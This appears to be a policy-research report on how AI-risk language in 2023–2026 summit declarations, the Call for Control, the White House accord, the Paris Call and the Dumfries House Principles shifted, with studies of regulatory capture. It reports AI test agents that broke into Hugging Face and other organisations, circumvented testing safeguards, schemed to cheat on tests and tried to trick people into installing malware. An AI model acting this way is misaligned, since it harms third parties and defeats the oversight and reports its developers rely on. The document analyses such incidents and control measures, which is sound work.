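New governments explain part of this. Labour replaced the Conservatives in Britain in July 2024, Donald Trump returned to the White House in January 2025, and the renamings in both countries came under the new governments. *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?* (Alanoca and Okolo, 2026) describes the Paris summit as taking place amid "deregulatory fever" and "anti-safety narratives" in the first months of Trump's term. But Emmanuel Macron and Narendra Modi, who hosted the two summits that moved away from "safety", already led France and India at the time of the Bletchley summit.

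Competition better explains what those hosts wanted. France announced €109 billion of investment at its summit, and India attracted more than $250 billion in infrastructure commitments at its own, according to Business Standard (2026). A host seeking investors has little reason to fill the programme with talk of disasters. Rivalry with China clearly shaped the American position, from Vance's speech to CAISI's tests of foreign systems. It explains less about the declarations, since China signed both. Rivalry can also lead to more testing, because a government that distrusts a rival's models will want to know what is in them.

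A third explanation is that more countries had joined, and the newcomers had other priorities. Abhishek Singh, one of the lead organisers in New Delhi, told Transformer that "the conversations have moved on from Bletchley Park". Developing countries often worry more about access to AI than about catastrophes it might cause. Lucia Velasco asked why an AI superpower would discuss its national security with a country far behind it in AI. She and her coauthors had proposed a small core group for advanced AI and a broader track for everyone else.

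Some people who work on AI safety thought the wider membership corrected a past omission. Niki Iliadis of The Future Society said that the field "has not done a good job" of bringing in the global south, "which is a flaw". Rachel Adams, who founded the Global Centre on AI Governance in South Africa, agreed that mainstream discussions had left out the expertise and circumstances of those countries. She and her partners used the summit to launch a research network on AI safety for the global south.

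Membership alone cannot account for the Delhi text, because a larger group can add skills and access to a declaration without deleting "risk". Of the 28 countries from Bletchley, all but Nigeria and Türkiye were on the official list of endorsers, and none publicly made keeping the word a condition of endorsing. It seems more likely that the hosts wanted as many signatures as possible and avoided terms that might put a country off. They delayed the release by a day to collect more signatures.

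Critics from several directions thought too much had been conceded. Nicolas Miailhe of AI Safety Connect, a group that organises international discussions, feared "a dilution of what was started at Bletchley". Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute took the American signature as evidence that the agenda was "AI-industry approved". Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who campaigns on AI safety, was milder and thought it important that there were "any commitments at all". Alanoca and Okolo welcomed a summit with a less Western agenda, but objected that the organisers kept civil society groups out of the main discussions while heads of technology companies took part.

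Some analysts expected little from New Delhi because the pledges from the first three summits had been vague. Others blamed the hosts for not following up on earlier promises. RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* (2025), a commentary from a British defence think tank, criticises the Paris programme for giving companies no place to report on the frameworks they had promised in Seoul. It also says the organisers sidelined the scientists behind the International AI Safety Report, and describes banners in the main hall that read "AI Science, not Science Fiction".

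Singh accepted that there were risks, but said that "over the last two years, the worst has not come true". Two years without a disaster are weak evidence about the risk of a rare one, and provide little information about models that did not exist at the time. Shortly before the summit, Anthropic and OpenAI had warned that they could no longer rule out serious risks from their latest models.

One governance expert told Transformer that the main thing was to keep holding the summits, so that governments would have a forum "if something bad happens in the world". In July 2026, eleven months before the next summit was due, OpenAI's test agents broke into Hugging Face.

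## The declarations of September to December 2026

OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. Anthropic and Meta also revealed that their models had hacked other organisations during tests, according to *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* in The Straits Times. By early December, governments and companies had issued four joint texts on the control of advanced AI: a call by political leaders, an accord at the White House, a declaration in Paris and a set of principles named after a Scottish country house.

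### Warnings from inside the companies

On 28 July, 1,134 people working at frontier developers published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They wanted tools that could slow automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). The signatories included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and people from OpenAI, Google and Meta.

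The letter was about speed rather than break-ins. Fortune (2026) reported that the signatories wanted companies and governments to coordinate internationally on the tools. The usual objection to a pause is that it would give China an advantage. Some experts had suggested an agreement like those on nuclear weapons, with verification and limits on both sides.

The US government was already intervening in individual releases. According to Fortune, the Trump administration had spent two months restricting frontier models, with few rules and little transparency. Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers.

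In September the warnings became more dramatic. On the 3rd, the sponsors of three state frontier AI laws called the agents' behaviour "a warning shot to us all" in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026). They listed agents that had schemed to cheat on tests, hacked real companies and tried to trick people into installing malicious software. On the 8th, Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, warned that AI could kill the human race by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, a safety executive at Anthropic, put the chance of that at more than 10 percent.

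Days later Amodei, OpenAI's Sam Altman and xAI's Elon Musk all called for slower development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay of 12 September, Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators in the companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. He published a second part shortly before the Dumfries House Principles came out in December. Around the same time, OpenAI published a statement titled *People Must Remain in Control of the Future*. LaCasse treats both as contributions to the debate on AI regulation.

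In their joint texts that autumn, governments and companies mostly described AI risk as a problem of control rather than pace. The two problems suggest different remedies. If AI is advancing too quickly, developers should slow down even if every current model is behaving well, whereas a company can respond to poor control by adding better monitoring without slowing down.

### The Call for Control

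On 16 September the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared AI companies to arms manufacturers, telling the news agency NTB that the government would have stepped in if three heads of military companies had said they were losing control of their products (Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026)). Five days later he and the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, launched the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models in New York. Støre said they were responding to concerns from representatives of AI companies (Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026)).

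Støre explained his reasons more plainly than most drafters of diplomatic texts do. His remarks are good evidence that company warnings prompted the initiative, but they do not show that any company supplied its wording.

The Call is about 240 words long. The leaders write that they have "recently" seen AI systems "circumventing testing safeguards, exploiting vulnerabilities and gaining unauthorized access to real-world systems". They attribute this behavior to the AI systems themselves and do not mention weapons or malicious users. The underlying problem, in their account, is that development may outpace people's ability to manage the risks, a point for which they cite "leading scientists and executives".

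They make three requests:

- Companies should write transparent safety protocols that include "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and independent evaluation, and give evaluators enough access to assess the risks.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and help countries in every region to get expertise and trusted evaluation.
- UN member states should "explore creating" an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

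The word "mandatory" is odd here because it appears in a request to companies about protocols they would write themselves, and a company can waive its own rules. The leaders do not ask any government to require the tests by law. Hindustan Times (2026) reports that the Call creates neither a mandatory testing regime nor a new UN agency.

Støre compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The comparison suggests inspectors with a right of entry, but the leaders committed only to exploring the idea. They accepted the executives' warning but did not ask for the slowdown that several of those executives had just proposed.

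Press reports differ on who signed. The President of the Republic of Finland published a list of 22 names, and the office's Finnish-language announcement, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), describes them as 22 leaders from 20 countries. Finland's president and prime minister both signed, and Ursula von der Leyen signed for the European Commission. The launch list does not include France, Britain, China, India, Japan or the United States. The Straits Times called Singapore the only Asian country involved, but Bahrain, Kazakhstan and the United Arab Emirates are also on the list. The Call remained open to other leaders.

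UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed the Call on the day it was launched. Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026) reports that he had already named "runaway artificial intelligence" as one of three existential threats, along with the climate crisis and deepening inequality. According to WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026), he also welcomed the UN scientific panel's brief on loss of human control, which came out the same day. Scientists and politicians therefore presented the incidents to the General Assembly together, in much the same terms.

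On 23 September, Altman and Amodei briefed the UN Security Council on the risks of AI, the Associated Press reported. Company heads had attended AI summits since Bletchley, but the Council is responsible for international peace and security, so briefing it treated AI as a security threat. The Paris Call later listed the meeting among the work it builds on.

Støre and Stubb also held an online meeting with leaders from 31 countries. Experts from interested states were then to study possible international mechanisms. Romania's foreign minister used the meeting to raise cyber threats, disinformation and the military use of AI, according to Cotidianul's *Ministrul Dan Neculăescu*. The Call does not mention disinformation or armies. The word "control" is broad enough for each government to include its own concerns, which helps to attract supporters but makes it harder to tell what they agree on.

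### The White House accord

On 29 September President Trump and six companies signed a one-page text with two titles, the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence" and the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. Of the seven companies that made commitments to the White House in 2023, Amazon, Inflection and Microsoft did not sign.

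The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes most of the document. Each company is to set up four layers of checks:

1. Internal controls "monitor the capabilities and alignment" of models during training and deployment. They cover areas "like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats", and are meant to ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
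2. An internal team makes sure that the controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same things.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal team and the auditors.

(The CNA report quoted earlier has "unexpected" where The Tribune has "unintended". The difference matters a little, because a company might fully expect a model to try something it never intended.)

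Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, gave the same three areas, in the same order, as examples of "demonstrable risks" when he renamed the American testing institute in June 2025. This suggests that the list came from the administration's existing vocabulary, although the areas are common enough that the companies could also have chosen them. The clause about hacking is new, and it closely fits what had happened that summer.

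The signatories state that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", but they do not say why a model might start hacking. In Entman's terms, the accord identifies a problem and a remedy and assigns responsibility for the future, but it does not diagnose what went wrong.

The accord's remedy comes from corporate auditing. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* explains that banks and listed companies already use outside auditors so that managers are not the only people who judge their own controls. Financial auditors work to detailed public standards, but the accord has none, so a company could ask its auditor to examine a single control and still claim to have met the commitment. The accord also names no auditors or supervising agency and sets no penalties.

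Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary. The signatories wrote only that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* concludes that the United States is keeping to self-regulation.

The libertarian Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* defends that choice. It argues that companies can adapt their controls as models change, and that auditors may find a flaw before it hurts anyone. It also argues that the Federal Trade Commission could punish a company for breaking a public promise, which would give the accord some force without a new law. That would work best for a promise with a clear test, such as having a board committee by a certain date. Proving that a company's controls were not "robust" would be much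 harder. Cato criticizes the document for leaving companies unsure when the government may intervene and with what tools.

Semafor reported the first deadlines on 3 December, in an article that LaCasse summarises. The White House's AI task force expects companies to have their internal teams and outside evaluators in place by 31 December, and their controls and board committees by 31 January 2027. Evaluators will therefore have little to check for the first month, though starting them early may be sensible if they help to design the controls. The consequences of missing a deadline are unknown.

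### "Super Intelligence"

On the day of the accord, Trump also signed the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an order directing federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in official correspondence, websites, reports and policy documents. Agencies do not have to rewrite earlier regulations and contracts, and the wording of statutes does not change. According to the text in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, the executive branch "will not acknowledge" the older terms in any applicable setting.

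The stated reason for the new term is that it better captures the "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities" of the technology. Hindustan Times interprets the change as an effort to improve the technology's reputation. It cites a Quinnipiac University poll in which 71 percent of respondents wanted stricter limits on AI and 73 percent would oppose a new data centre in their community.

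The term is an odd choice, because superintelligence is what researchers who worry about losing control of AI fear most, and the administration now uses nearly the same word to advertise the technology's benefits. A company can sign an accord on "Super Intelligence" without agreeing that such systems exist, but a reader abroad may think it has agreed to that.

For now, the order defines "Super Intelligence" as whatever existing law means by "artificial intelligence". That probably includes ordinary software, such as a program that sorts job applications. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the president's science adviser had 60 days to draft a new federal definition, so it was due by 28 November. The new definition must reflect the "continuously advancing technological frontier", according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump mandates 'super intelligence'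 replace 'AI' in US government*.

Those instructions could conflict. If the new definition covers only the most advanced models, models will drop out of it as better ones appear, which is also a problem with the Bletchley definition of frontier AI. An agency with a five-year-old chatbot would then not be allowed to call it "AI", even though it no longer counted as "Super Intelligence".

The order also makes it harder to compare texts by their vocabulary. A search for "AI" will miss new federal documents on the subject, and a search for "superintelligence" may return a memo about office software.

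### The Paris Call

Emmanuel Macron brought governments and companies together on 9 November. The prime ministers of Britain, Canada, Finland, Japan, the Netherlands and Norway took part, as did Altman, Amodei, Microsoft's president Brad Smith and a UN representative (cash.ch's *KI-Risiken*). Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, joined remotely, but the United States did not sign the resulting declaration, the Paris Call for AI safety and security.

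The full text from the Government of the Netherlands lists nine governments: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Five of them had already backed the Call for Control. The nine companies are Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. Hugging Face signed alongside the company whose agents had broken into it. Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, which had signed in Washington, are not listed, and neither are China, Germany and the European Commission.

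The signatories want to focus on "dangerous misuse, including in the cyber and CBRN domains", and on "risks arising from growing autonomy or model misalignment, including loss of control". These are almost exactly the Frontier Model Forum's three domains. The governments at Bletchley had mentioned biotechnology and "issues of control", and the ministers in Seoul had described chemical and biological weapons. In Paris, governments used the companies' abbreviation, CBRN, and explicitly mentioned "misalignment".

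Joint authorship is the obvious explanation for the shared list, but the list does not prove that the companies wrote that paragraph. Three of the Forum's four founders (Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI) signed the Paris Call, and the signatories say that their common framework will build on "existing frameworks". But by then officials could also have seen similar terms in the International AI Safety Report, which first appeared in 2024, or in the European Code of Practice of 2025.

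Developers and governments took on different duties, and some are much firmer than others.

The firmest promise is to "ensure strict compliance with rigorous safety standards" that national authorities establish or recognise, under those authorities' oversight. Its effect depends on each country's standards, and a developer in a country without any could keep the promise without doing anything new.

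Developers also "commit" to installing mechanisms that can shut down models, "including during training and internal use". This clause best fits the summer's incidents, which happened in tests rather than in products, but it applies only to operations "within their control". A company cannot shut down copies of a model whose weights it has released, and it might also be unable to shut down an agent that has copied itself to somebody else's server.

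The language on independent evaluation is softer. Developers will support it "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and, in the same sentence, "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices". A company could use these conditions to refuse almost any particular request.

The signatories compromised on open models. They acknowledge the danger of abliteration, a technique that edits a model's weights so that it stops refusing harmful requests, but add that any response should preserve the benefits of open-weight development. The wording suits Hugging Face and Mistral AI, whose business depends on open models, but a government that wanted cheap access to AI could also have asked for it.

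Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers. They recognised the need for laws to clarify who is accountable for large-scale damage, partly to give AI companies legal certainty. The signatories recognised the value of stronger reporting when sharing information about "AI control incidents", but agreed only to explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help".

### The Dumfries House Principles

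King Charles III invited companies and others to a meeting at Dumfries House in Scotland. The two months of negotiation that followed produced ten principles, which the Ditchley Foundation drafted. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI are among the supporters. The companies promise that AI will be "safe, honest and transparent by design" and that people will always control it. LaCasse also mentions principles on prudence, fairness and human dignity, and says the main goals are to protect the environment and make sure AI serves people. It is unclear whether the principles bind anyone.

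Environmental harm had been on the fringe programme at Bletchley in 2023 and in the Paris statement of 2025, but company safety frameworks mostly do not cover it. It may have been included here partly because the king, who hosted, has campaigned on the environment for decades. In his speech he thanked the participants for listening to one another through "robust debate, and on occasion, disagreement".

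Demis Hassabis, the founder of Google DeepMind, warned against building AI as an "unaccountable, fully autonomous, or conscious entity that we risk ceding control to". The danger he describes is that people give control away, for example by letting a system run a company's finances with nobody checking its decisions. The Call for Control describes a different danger, that AI systems get past the safeguards people have set. Better test environments would help with that danger but would not stop people from giving control away.

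| | Call for Control | White House accord | Paris Call | Dumfries House Principles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date in 2026 | 21 September | 29 September | 9 November | 4 December |
| Risks named | AI systems that evade test safeguards and enter real systems | Cyber, biological and chemical threats; models that hack | Misuse, including cyber and CBRN; misalignment and loss of control; removal of safeguards | Loss of human control; environmental harm |
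| Cause assigned | Development that outpaces oversight | None stated | Malicious users, growing autonomy, misalignment | Implied: AI that does not put people first |
| Remedy | Testing, independent evaluation, shared incident reports, perhaps an international institution | Internal controls, internal team, outside auditor, board committee | Common evaluation methods, shutdown mechanisms, alerts, protection for whistleblowers | Safe, honest and transparent design |
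| Signatories | 22 leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission | President Trump and six companies | Nine governments and nine companies | Companies |
| Notable absences | Britain, China, France, the United States; all companies | Amazon, Microsoft; all other governments | China, Germany, the United States; Google, Meta, Nvidia, xAI | Governments |
| Firmest wording | AI "must remain" under human control | Companies "implement" controls | "Commit to ensure strict compliance" | Human control at all times |
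| Weakest wording | "Explore creating" an institution | "It may make sense to codify" | "Exploring whether" a mechanism would help | Legal force unclear |

Anthropic and OpenAI are the only companies known to have signed all three texts open to them. Before signing, they had helped disclose the incidents and had asked for a slower pace, so their influence is hard to separate from that of the incidents.

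### Did the incidents change the wording?

Declarations from earlier years mostly treat uncontrolled AI as something that might happen. By autumn 2026 governments were describing events.

| Text | Wording on AI that acts without permission | Possible or observed? |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | "Unintended issues of control" | Possible |
| Seoul ministers' statement, 2024 | Evading oversight, getting round safeguards, self-copying | Possible |
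| Paris statement, February 2025 | None | |
| *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, 2025 | "Deceptive and harmful behavior" | Observed |
| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | None | |
| Call for Control, September 2026 | "Unauthorized access to real-world systems" | Observed |
| White House accord, September 2026 | "Hack or access technical systems in unintended ways" | A behaviour to prevent |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | "AI control incidents" | A category for reporting |

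The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, whose supporters include eleven former heads of state and ministers, is the exception among the older texts. It stated in 2025 that some AI systems had "already exhibited deceptive and harmful behavior". Experts and retired politicians were describing AI misbehavior as something that had already happened a year before serving leaders did. The incidents probably changed who would say so in public, and how specifically. The term "unauthorized access" is close to the language of a criminal charge and much more specific than "harmful behavior".

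The best comparison is between the two meetings that Macron hosted in France. At the AI Action Summit in February 2025, the only risks participants promised to address were those to "information integrity". Twenty-one months later, participants at the second meeting wrote about CBRN and loss of control. The word "risk" appears once in the first text, thirteen times in the second, and five times in the much shorter Call for Control. Neither of the new texts uses the word "voluntary", which the governments in New Delhi had used ten times, though neither is legally binding.

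The two Paris meetings had different guests, however. China and India signed at the first but not the second, and nine governments can agree on stronger language than 58 can. Models had also improved over those months, and company heads had become much more outspoken. The incidents may have had some of their effect through these executives, since a chief executive who comments on a break-in the company has disclosed adds a warning to the evidence of danger. The leaders behind the Call for Control cited both the incidents and the executives' warnings.

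The summer's incidents most plausibly explain particular phrases in the declarations. Without them, it is hard to see why six companies would have promised the president that their models would not hack, or why developers in Paris would have singled out "training and internal use". The incidents are a less convincing explanation for the list of dangers as a whole, because biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks had been on company lists since 2023, and nothing that happened in July 2026 made biological weapons more likely.

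The leaders' remedy also does not quite match the problem they described. Their first request is for testing before deployment, but the agents escaped during tests, before any customer had used them. More testing could add to the danger if the test environments are insecure. A remedy aimed at the incidents would address how companies isolate, monitor and stop agents. The accord's controls during training and the Paris shutdown clause come closer, perhaps because company engineers knew what had failed.

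### Whether the terms favour self-policing

A more sceptical reading is that companies and governments chose a vocabulary that leaves the companies in charge. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarises the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and *police yourselves*", and sees the accord as Washington's response to the worst run of AI safety failures so far. Trump himself praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing".

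Matthias Spielkamp, who heads the Berlin civil rights group AlgorithmWatch, objected to the Call for Control on different grounds. He argued in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that politicians were overlooking that they had lost control of the companies rather than of a technology. He said a global agreement would take years, but in the meantime the European Union and the United States could enforce European law and existing laws against hacking, and make developers liable. He thought the threat of prison for executives, or fines in the billions, would soon end the irresponsible behaviour.

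The wording of the Call gives him some support. The leaders write that "AI systems" got round safeguards, but do not name the companies that built, ran and failed to contain those systems. If people hired by a security firm to test its defences had broken into another business, officials would ask who had supervised them, and the victim would probably sue. According to Basu, The New York Times reported on the day Trump signed the accord that OpenAI's leaders had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the first break-ins. If that is right, "loss of control" is an incomplete description, because managers who could have acted on a warning did not.

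The internal team would report to directors as well as executives, so the accord's board committee might help in such a case, but only if the directors were willing to overrule the executives.

Some of the evidence suggests that companies did not choose all of these terms to avoid regulation. Amodei called the accord only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, presented it as proof that the companies were "accepting responsibility", so at least one signatory wanted more than the administration was offering. The government had also spent the early summer restricting particular models, so it was not leaving the industry alone. The leaders behind the Call asked for international verification, and the Paris signatories accepted oversight by national authorities.

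The terms probably favour neither side, because they fit almost any arrangement. "Independent evaluation" is an example. An outside evaluator might find that a new model can still break out of its test environment, while the developer wants to release it anyway. The Call says the evaluator should have had enough access to discover this, but not who must act on it. Under the accord, the finding goes to a committee of the company's board, and the public might never hear of it. In Paris the signatories agreed to publish non-sensitive findings, and a national authority could intervene if its own standards allowed. None of the three texts gives the evaluator the power to stop the release.

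## Studies of how risk framings spread and change

Researchers have used interviews, Senate hearings, public comments, manifestos and survey experiments to study company influence, expert networks and public attitudes to AI risk. Most of this work concerns companies. It gives better evidence of who had a chance to shape how AI risk was described than of whose description governments adopted.

### What each explanation predicts

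A shared description of AI risk could come from common evidence, shared experts, company influence or state interest. Each explanation implies a different order of events, so researchers could in principle use dated texts to tell them apart.

| Explanation | When wording should change | Who should use it first | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common evidence | Soon after an important test result or incident | Whoever sees the evidence first, then bodies that have no contact with one another | Wording changes although nothing new has come to light |
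| Shared experts | After researchers publish a term or begin to advise a body | Researchers, then the bodies they advise | Bodies without such advisers adopt it just as early |
| Company influence | After meetings, written comments or lobbying | Developers, then the governments that deal with them most | Governments used it first, or chose terms that developers opposed |
| State interest | After an election, a new rivalry or a decision to host a summit | Governments, then companies that want their approval | Governments with opposite interests choose the same words |

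Developers test their own models and often see the evidence first, so it is hard to tell whether governments come to share their view because of the evidence or because of company influence. Suppose a developer reports in March that its model can find serious flaws in banking software, and in April a finance ministry warns of "AI-enabled vulnerability discovery", the developer's own phrase. The ministry may have responded to the finding, to the company's lobbyists, or to both. A second ministry that has no dealings with the developer would be a useful comparison. If it gives a similar warning in its own words, the finding was probably enough to cause concern, but if it uses the same phrase, it probably got the phrase from someone else.

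### What regulatory capture means

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) cites three features that make AI prone to regulatory capture: the technology changes quickly, companies know more about it than regulators do, and a few companies hold most of the resources.

*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) classes a policy as capture only if it goes against the public interest and results from industry influence through a particular channel. A government could therefore copy a developer's phrase into law without this being capture, as long as the law served the public.

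The first condition is hard to apply because people disagree about what the public interest is. The experts Wei and colleagues interviewed named 14 goals for AI regulation, and only preventing harm came up in most of the interviews.

People also use the accusation of regulatory capture to argue for opposite policies. In the economist George Stigler's classic 1971 theory, established firms want strict rules because these keep out competitors. Most of the experts, however, feared that companies would get weak rules or none, and only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors. *Law Proofing the Future* warns that lawmakers who hurry to protect the public may expose it to capture, which is a reason to regulate less. Wei and colleagues point out that companies make the accusation too, sometimes in ways that seem to serve their own interests.

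### Seventeen interviews on company influence

Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024, mostly with people in the United States. They spoke to congressional staff, academics, and experts at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation. They showed interviewees a list of ways industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI.

| Channel | Interviews, out of 17 | Example from the interviews |
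|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Companies promote their own policies as the default for regulation |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings and dinners with officials |
| Academic capture | 10 | Companies fund laboratories and provide computing power |
| Information management | 9 | Companies withhold details of their training data |
| Status | 7 | Officials defer to technical experts and admire chief executives |
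| Media capture | 7 | Companies pay for articles and co-host events |
| Donations and gifts | 4 | Investors support candidates who oppose regulation |
| Procedural obstruction | 1 | Companies delay the work of standards bodies |
| Information overload | 1 | Companies send an agency a large number of comments |

Agenda-setting is the channel of influence most closely related to risk framing. Experts named Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and the 2023 White House commitments as examples, and a think tank executive worried that such announcements in effect set the agenda for regulation. A British policy expert described workshops where companies help officials decide which AI harms are important. An AI ethics researcher complained that police, military and surveillance uses go unnoticed because attention is on chatbots and image generators.

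A former congressional staffer said that companies like to argue about technical details, where they know more than anyone else, and compared this to disputing a military strategy with generals who produce all the statistics. The British expert added that a technical debate can exclude groups that have a stake in the policy but no engineers. A framework full of capability thresholds could have this effect even if it was meant only to be precise.

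Concern about agenda-setting was widespread among the experts interviewed, but the interviews do not measure how much agenda-setting changed policy. The researchers found some interviewees through people they knew, and interviewed nobody then working for a company that develops general-purpose models. They also showed interviewees a list of channels, which may have led them to mention some they would not have raised on their own. The interviews took place before the Seoul summit and before any of the state laws on frontier AI.

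Most of the experts did not believe that US policy on general-purpose AI had already been captured. Wei and colleagues warn against concluding that it had, and add that self-regulation can often be beneficial.

### Safety tests as an argument against regulation

Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, explain how a safety practice could serve a company's interest in avoiding regulation. Their argument about model evaluations has four steps:

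1. Developers present evaluations as rigorous enough to show when a model has become dangerous.
2. They also say that the science of evaluation is too young for lawmakers to rely on.
3. Companies, governments and universities invest in improving the science, which makes evaluations look more authoritative.
4. Voluntary if-then commitments based on evaluations come to seem sufficient, and binding rules can wait.

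Yew and Judge quote developers who described the science of risk evaluation as immature. OpenAI called it "nascent" in a 2023 response to a request for comment. In 2024, Dario Amodei wrote about California's SB 1047 that this immaturity was "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early".

The first two steps are less contradictory than they may seem. A doctor can reasonably use an unreliable screening test to decide who needs a second examination and still oppose a law that quarantines everyone who tests positive. Similarly, a developer could trust its evaluations enough to add safeguards but not enough to want the evaluations written into law. Yew and Judge say that officials should also ask what evaluations do for the companies that promote them, but do not say that evaluations fail to protect anyone.

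Later events only partly fit the argument. Voluntary frameworks did not prevent binding rules for long, since California, New York and Illinois passed laws requiring them. But those laws let developers set their own thresholds, much as Yew and Judge would expect. Their account is hard to test because it could explain both a state passing no law and a state writing company practice into law.

Their best documentary example concerns open-source software. In 2021 Google asked the European Union to clarify that the AI Act did not cover such software, and the final Act exempts it with some exceptions. This order of events is consistent with company influence. To show that the exemption depended on Google's request, a researcher would also need to know who else had asked for it and what officials had already planned.

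### Who testified in the Senate

A subcommittee of the US Senate Judiciary Committee held six hearings on AI oversight in 2023 and 2024. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, sorted the 15 hours of testimony into themes and found three beliefs that industry witnesses frequently expressed and senators took up:

- AI will bring tremendous benefits.
- Nobody can stop its development.
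- American companies must lead, so that AI reflects American values.

All three make any rule that would slow development look harmful, futile or unpatriotic. They don't describe a danger, so senators could accept all three and still worry about biological weapons.

Leach argues that these ideas passed from industry to senators, and one pair of quotations supports this well. At the first hearing, Sam Altman said AI might one day help cure cancer and address climate change, but that current systems could not. At the second, the subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, gave the same two examples of "enormously productive uses" but omitted Altman's caveat.

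In other examples, the senators spoke before the company witnesses. Leach pairs a remark by NVIDIA's chief scientist that the AI genie was "already out of the bottle" with a similar one by Senator Cory Booker, but Booker spoke at the first hearing and the NVIDIA witness at the third. Leach also quotes executives of NVIDIA and Deep Media on international rivalry, but they testified after Senator Chris Coons had raised the spread of Chinese values through AI at the first hearing. The senators may have heard these ideas from companies beforehand, or the companies may have told the senators what the senators already believed.

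Industry's share of the witnesses depends on who is counted. Leach writes that witnesses "overwhelmingly represent the technology industry" and at one point gives the figure as ten of sixteen, but the paper's list has 21 witnesses. Eight are listed only as industry, three combine industry with research, and two more used to work in industry. The share is therefore 38 percent if only the first eight count and 62 percent if all thirteen do.

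### What public comments contain

US agencies often invite the public to comment before they write rules or guidance. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner has argued that well-resourced participants can use this process to overwhelm regulators with technical material, which she calls information capture. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of it in 40 AI consultations by ten federal agencies. They collected 13,698 comments and removed short submissions, mass campaigns and supplementary files, which left 2,664. They then used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited.

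Businesses did not cite many sources in their comments to regulators. The table shows how many sources other groups cited for each one cited by a business, for comments of the same length.

| Commenter | Sources per business source |
|---|---|
| Universities | 2.4 |
| Civil society organisations | 2.3 |
| Government bodies | 2.2 |
| Trade associations and coalitions | 1.7 |
| Individuals | 0.6 |

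Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did, while businesses relied mainly on websites. Trade associations, which often speak for the same businesses, cited legal sources more than three times as often as businesses did. Businesses may describe their own experience and leave the legal arguments to their associations.

The researchers found no reliable difference between how much businesses and other commenters cited their own work, although they had expected businesses to do so more. Thirty-eight commenters, including universities and civil society groups, accounted for 55 percent of all self-citations. When businesses cited their own research, 64 percent of it had not yet been peer reviewed, compared with 39 percent for universities.

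These results are evidence against a simple version of information capture, though not against company influence in general. A company can send an agency its own test data without citing anything, or make its case in a private meeting. Tran and colleagues also counted sources rather than risk terms, so their results cannot show whether a phrase such as "frontier model" reached an agency through a company's comment.

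The researchers call civil society groups "honest brokers", who widen an agency's options, and businesses "issue advocates", who narrow them. These labels go further than the data allow because the researchers, as they acknowledge, did not record which policies the comments supported. A campaign group could, for example, cite fifty varied sources in support of a single demand.

### Access and influence

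Most figures in this debate measure companies' access to officials rather than their influence over them. A company has access if officials meet it, invite it to testify or read its comments, and influence if they then do something they would not otherwise have done. According to Wei and colleagues, industry hired 85 percent of the lobbyists who worked on AI in Washington in 2023. One of their interviewees said that AI companies accounted for 77 percent of the meetings on AI that senior European Commission members registered that year.

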